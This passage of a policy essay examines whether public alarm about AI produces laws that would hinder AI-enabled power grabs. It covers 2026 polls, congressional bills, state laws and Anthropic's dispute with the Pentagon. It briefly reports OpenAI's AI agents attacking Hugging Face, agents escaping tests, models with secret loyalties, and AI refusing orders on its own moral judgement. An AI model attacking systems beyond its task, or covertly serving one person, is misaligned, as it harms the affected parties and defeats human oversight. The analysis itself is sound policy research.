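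This law had published warnings, a draft remedy with support in both parties, and an event in 2019 that drew attention to the problem, but no president willing to give up power. The reform of the Electoral Count Act took nothing from Biden that he wanted. It limited a largely ceremonial role that Harris would perform in January 2025, and Republicans had their own reasons to want that role limited. Neither party could be sure whether the old ambiguities would next help it or its opponents. By contrast, limiting emergency powers always takes power from the sitting president, so members of his party have to choose between the reform and their own president.

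Many laws against AI-enabled power grabs would resemble the emergencies bill more than the electoral one. A rule that military AI must not obey the president alone reduces the power of whoever is president when it passes. Legislators could weaken the president's objection by delaying the rule until after the next election, since nobody yet knows who will hold the office then. But that would leave the weakness unrepaired for up to four years, which is a serious drawback if AI is advancing quickly.

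### Attention and majority opinion

Public attention seems to bring policy closer to what voters want across many issues. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) estimated public support in each US state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and law enforcement, and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. States were more likely to follow the majority on issues that received more public attention. Public attention was among the largest influences the paper found, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was.

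That is evidence for the weak thesis, but Lax and Phillips did not run an experiment, so part of the effect could come from other differences between prominent and obscure issues. Their method also requires voters to have opinions that pollsters can measure, as they do on abortion and the death penalty. Few voters have a settled view on the procedure for ending a state of emergency, so legislators may have no majority to follow until someone explains the problem, and the explanation may itself divide people by party.

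Public attention also helps repair a gap if most voters want it closed. In January 2021, many of Trump's supporters wanted Pence to use the gap, and more attention increased the pressure on him to do so. Secret Congress, the idea that bipartisan laws pass more easily when few people are watching, may describe some repairs better than Lax and Phillips's results do. Both apply to the electoral reform, since the attack drew wide attention to the subject, but the bill itself attracted little enough interest to pass inside a spending package just before Christmas.

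### Repairs that nobody remembers

The cases in this comparison are famous because something went wrong or because a president watched a film. If a scholar's article had pointed out a gap in 1995 and led a committee's lawyers to fix it in a technical bill the next year, the comparison would not include the case, because hardly anybody would remember the weakness.

Looking only at scandals can make timely repair seem rarer than it is. Suppose scholars publish 100 weaknesses. Legislatures quietly repair 50, someone exploits 10 before they are repaired, and the other 40 stay open and unused. A historian who hears only about the 10 scandals will conclude that publication never leads to repair in time, even though repair came first for 50 of the 60 weaknesses that were either repaired or exploited.

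The same problem affects the evidence on private warnings, probably more severely. A published warning that led to a quiet repair at least remains in print, but if a lawyer privately tells a committee about a gap and the committee closes it under an unremarkable heading, there may be no record connecting the two. Private briefings that failed, like those on Section 215, are better documented because their failure eventually became news. The record could therefore make both methods look less effective than they are, and it is hard to tell which one it understates more.

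Some failures are missing as well. No count would include someone who read about a gap and used it discreetly enough to avoid a scandal, or an official who learned of it in a confidential briefing and did the same.

A fairer test would start with the warnings instead of the disasters. A researcher could collect every law review article from a given year that urged Congress to close a gap in the limits on presidential power, then follow each gap for twenty years to see whether Congress closed it, whether anyone exploited it, and which came first. To study private warnings, someone would have to keep a confidential register of what experts told legislators and when, and open it to researchers once the gaps were closed.

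## What awareness of AI risk has produced in law

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2026, and we can check which laws followed. But people who fear that AI will escape human control, take their jobs or raise their electricity bills may never have considered that a president or a chief executive could use it to seize power. Laws written to address their fears might do nothing about that danger.

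### What the polls measure

In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The article adds that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. This is support for rules against rogue AI, but such rules would not necessarily prevent a power grab, because an army of robots that obeys one man is also under human control.

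In a June 2026 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 63 per cent of Americans said they would rather ban AI outright than leave it unregulated, Common Dreams reported. Nearly 80 per cent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Because the first choice was between a ban and no rules, the 63 per cent figure mainly shows how few people want no rules.

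AI also mattered in the midterm elections of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called them a "crucial or major factor". Because the question combined AI with data centres, voters angry about construction near their homes would have given the same answer as voters who feared for democracy.

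A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025 came closer to measuring concern about the misuse of power. It found that 77 per cent worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos. It also found that 48 per cent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, while 24 per cent would allow it. Neither result necessarily shows concern about a leader escaping the checks on his power, because political chaos could also mean fake videos at election time, and people may oppose AI targeting because the software makes mistakes.

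None of these questions was about a person using AI to take over a government. The polls therefore show that the public would welcome some regulation, but not that it understands this threat. A pollster could measure that understanding better by asking whether a president should be able to command military robots without anyone else's approval.

### Congress takes notice

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The concerns that AP reported were mostly about issues other than power grabs. Members asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and the energy that AI uses. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, came closer to the subject by raising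 the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, was concerned that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action based on its own moral judgement. Davidson and colleagues recommend a narrower safeguard of the same kind, in which AI systems refuse to help with a power grab. McGuire's concern is reasonable, since commanders need to know whether their equipment will work. But a legislator who had heard only this side of the argument might vote to ban such refusals altogether.

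Alarm grew much faster after the summer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were building systems they would be unable to control. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how, within days, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the attack. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill to require developers to test their models with government experts, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, hoped to make progress on it with her.

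Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risk the following week. Only the meeting itself was private. Sanders was campaigning publicly for a ban on superintelligence, and his invitation reached the press, so the briefing was more like ControlAI's meetings than the secret briefings on surveillance. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the same report, said most politicians were hearing directly from a researcher for the first time. That seems hard to believe after years of hearings and open letters, but a resignation may have persuaded people whom published analyses had not reached.

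In mid-September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House urged their leaders to take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. Their letter, which Common Dreams published in part, cited the Hugging Face attack and called such events "warning shots". Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might break out of their tests. As Birkland expects of a focusing event, the attack gave members of Congress a concrete example, a company whose systems had done it.

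Coxon's warning also provoked the kind of suspicion Leicht had predicted. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz had called the risk "scary stuff" in a television interview that week, so he apparently took the danger seriously even though he doubted the people who warned of it.

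The two most powerful Republicans in Washington were less receptive. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing AI. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This was an optimistic answer to fears of rogue AI, and a worse one to fears of an AI-enabled power grab. A president is one of the people most able to carry out such a power grab, so anyone worried about one would want a guardrail that does not depend on him.

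### What Congress had done by December

A few days after Coxon's warning, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that the policy window was open "for now". A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged it essentially shut until after the elections (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

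By 4 December, Congress had still not passed any of the main proposals to regulate frontier AI, and AP found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. Legislators had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. The table shows four of the leading bills, as Crowell & Moring describe them, and who would gain authority from each.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who would gain authority |
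|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Developers report incidents and undergo independent audits | The Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development or use |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Companies keep the ability to shut down their AI | The Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a shutdown after certain catastrophes |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development | A new federal agency |
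| **Human Control Over AI Act** (planned) | No models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist | Prosecutors, who could charge employees for disabling safeguards |

All four respond to AI that people cannot control, but parts of them would also make a power grab harder. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers AI that a company uses only internally, so it would remove some of the uncertainty that Stix and colleagues found in existing laws. An employee who knew he could go to prison for disabling a safeguard might refuse if his chief executive told him to.

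Other parts of the two bills could make a power grab easier. The president appoints the Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security and can dismiss them. A president who wanted to entrench himself could have one of them shut down the AI of a company that had refused to help him, and leave a more obliging competitor alone. Both bills limit these powers to a catastrophe or the imminent risk of one, but somebody has to decide whether that condition is met. Drafters could reduce the danger by requiring quick court approval or making the secretary show the evidence to both parties in Congress. They are unlikely to think of these safeguards if they worry only about rogue AI.

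A ban on superintelligence would also need careful wording. If it barred companies from releasing such a system but eventually let them build one, only insiders would have access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues list this kind of exclusive access among their main risk factors.

The President and the industry produced an accord instead of a law. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP reports that it consists mostly of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves open the possibility of regulation. An outside auditor could in principle find a secret loyalty that a chief executive had ordered, if the company gave it enough access and asked it to look. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary accord, and AP mentions nothing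 in it that limits what the president may do with AI. The accord therefore left company leaders and heads of state, two of the groups that Davidson and colleagues worry about, to supervise themselves.

### What the election changes

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will choose which bills come to a vote, and a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to help write some of them. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the bill, has not yet agreed to the changes.

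But a majority is not enough to override a presidential veto. If every Democrat and independent who sits with them voted for a bill, they would need 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Trump has said he favours kill switches, so he might sign a bill about those, but he would have much less reason to sign one that limited his own command of military AI.

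The new Democratic majority can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Democrats will ask how the Pentagon uses AI in military planning, what limits apply, and how its relationships with AI companies have influenced its decisions. The answers could show that a hypothetical gap in the law is being used in practice, and legislators find a documented practice easier to explain to voters.

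Alarm had therefore not produced a federal law on frontier AI in the three months after September. That is weak evidence about what alarm might eventually do, since Congress took about two years to respond to Snowden's leak and to the attack on the Capitol. It is more informative that voters and legislators acted in the meantime on data centres, which people can see and which affect their electricity bills. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also aims to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres.

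Export controls gained support even more suddenly. After a suspected Chinese espionage scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive broke in late October, Johnson joined the Democratic leader in backing restrictions on chip sales in the annual defence bill. In September he had said that Congress was less qualified than the companies to write rules for AI. The scandal gave him a familiar reason to act, the rivalry with China. Awareness of AI seems to speed up legislation, consistent with the weak thesis, but legislators have acted fastest on problems they already knew how to describe.

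### What the state laws cover

The states acted earlier, without waiting for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, and asked a group of experts to advise him. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had introduced SB 1047, revised a new bill, SB 53, to match the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. California's example shows that published analysis can lead to law before a disaster, at least when the governor has asked for the analysis and the law is milder than the one he vetoed.

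These laws would hinder a power grab only a little. SB 53 mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A leader's use of obedient AI to remove the checks on his power over several years would not meet this definition. The act also excludes lawful federal government activity, which could include many steps in a gradual power grab.

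Some of the act's provisions are still useful. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also describe how they protect unreleased models against unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. These requirements could expose a careless company or an engineer acting alone, but they would not stop a chief executive from authorising the same kind of change.

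The act's main whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. One who discovered a secret loyalty would have to argue that it endangered many lives or that the company had broken its published commitments. An engineer in another department might not have this protection. Legislators would need to know what a secret loyalty is before they could close both gaps by protecting anyone at an AI company who reports one.

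New York's act is similar. From 1 January 2027, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's ordinary rule, and sets up a state office to oversee them. An unauthorised change to a model is more likely to be discovered if outsiders learn of suspicious behaviour within days. But a system secretly serving someone might do what that person wanted without causing anything its developer would recognise as an incident.

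Independent audits would come closer to the oversight that Davidson and colleagues want. Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed who could carry them out. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. However, an auditor who tests only whether a model can help build a biological weapon will not discover whose orders the model would follow in a constitutional crisis.

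Even a much better state law could not settle who commands the army's AI, because states may not regulate the federal government's operations. A state can regulate the companies that sell AI to the federal government, but only Congress can pass a statute limiting how the Pentagon uses the AI it buys.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Public argument has come closest to limits of this kind in the dispute that prompted the open letter from Google and OpenAI employees. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful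 uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Amodei made his case privately in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. Anthropic thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". This gap in the law made the contract's wording important, because a contract that allows all lawful uses allows everything that legislators have not yet thought to forbid.

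In January 2026, while the emails continued, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's business, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement. Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that how the military fights is a decision for "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

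Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the first law allowed. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems and from work under its contracts.

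The judges disagreed about whether Anthropic's public criticism led to its exclusion, a question central to the debate over publicity. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them. If she is right, Anthropic suffered badly for arguing in the open, as opponents of publicity would expect. The majority in Washington found instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. On that view, the company would have lost the business even if Amodei had published nothing. Either way, his private emails had not changed the Pentagon's position, and he was sending them to the institution whose powers he wanted to limit.

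The appeals court's reasoning could also affect safeguards inside AI systems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the first law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the second covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a company, whatever its motives, manipulates its own product when it trains a model not to perform certain tasks. Lin had found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its contract limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, but the majority thought Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce them through training.

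Under this ruling, the Pentagon could treat training an AI to refuse to help with a power grab as a supply chain risk, at least if it judged that the AI might also refuse a lawful order. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Congress could settle the matter by stating that a disclosed safeguard against unlawful orders is not manipulation.

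The Pentagon's side also has a strong argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* (2026), Joel Thayer objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work. Hegseth similarly told Anthropic that his other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. A company that could decide what an elected government's army may do would itself have a worrying amount of power.

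Both positions lead towards legislation, because if existing law does not address what AI makes possible, and a private company should not fill the gap by contract, Congress has to fill it. The courts could not do so in these cases. The designation gave Anthropic a concrete injury and therefore standing, but only to challenge how the government had treated it. Neither ruling settled whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought that the full court would probably grant it.

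### Bills to limit military AI

The public dispute quickly produced bills. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that by 11 March, Democrats including Adam Schiff of California were drafting limits on both. On 17 March, 18 days after Trump's order, Senator Elissa Slotkin's office (2026) announced the AI Guardrails Act. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human had authorised it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a similar but more detailed bill in June.

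BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon had replied to Anthropic that its own guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance with AI and autonomous decisions to kill. But a defence secretary can rewrite guidelines. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that Hegseth's order of January 2026, which required vendors to accept "any lawful use", implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. This illustrates why Davidson and colleagues regard laws as more durable than policies.

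Slotkin's limits got unusually far, into the base text of the Senate's annual defence bill, which is the draft the Armed Services Committee started from. She told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that controversial provisions do not make it into the base text, and that she took their inclusion as a sign of bipartisan agreement. She has an interest in saying so, but the Republican-controlled committee did approve rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

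The Secret Congress argument and the case for publicity both seem partly right here. Slotkin's bill followed a loud public quarrel, but its provisions then advanced as part of a long, technical bill that few voters will read. She presented them as "left and right limits" on the Pentagon's use of AI, the kind of neutral language that Davidson and Hadshar recommend.

The wording may also have been easy to accept because it is weak. Slotkin's bill, as Responsible Statecraft quotes it, would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill "without appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase close to one in the department's existing directive. Officials would still have to decide what level is appropriate.

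A rule that a human must authorise lethal force does not specify which human, so the president could meet it by giving every order himself. Gillibrand's bill goes somewhat further by requiring senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions", according to MeriTalk. Requiring their approval would create witnesses and give more people a chance to object. But the president appoints the most senior officials and can dismiss them, so this check is much weaker than the distributed control that Davidson and colleagues propose, under which a court might be able to veto an order. MeriTalk also describes another bill that includes confidential and anonymous channels for reporting the misuse of AI.

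A ban on using AI to spy on Americans would be a greater obstacle to a power grab. A leader who wants to entrench himself needs to know who opposes him, and AI could read far more messages than the staff of any secret police force could. But if the ban applied only to the Pentagon, he could still use another agency.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In mid-November, the two chambers still had to agree on a common text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber has adopted.

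If they drop the limits on military AI, Slotkin can try again in 2027, when Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If she succeeds, a president who objected to the limits would have to veto the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him with many Republican votes.
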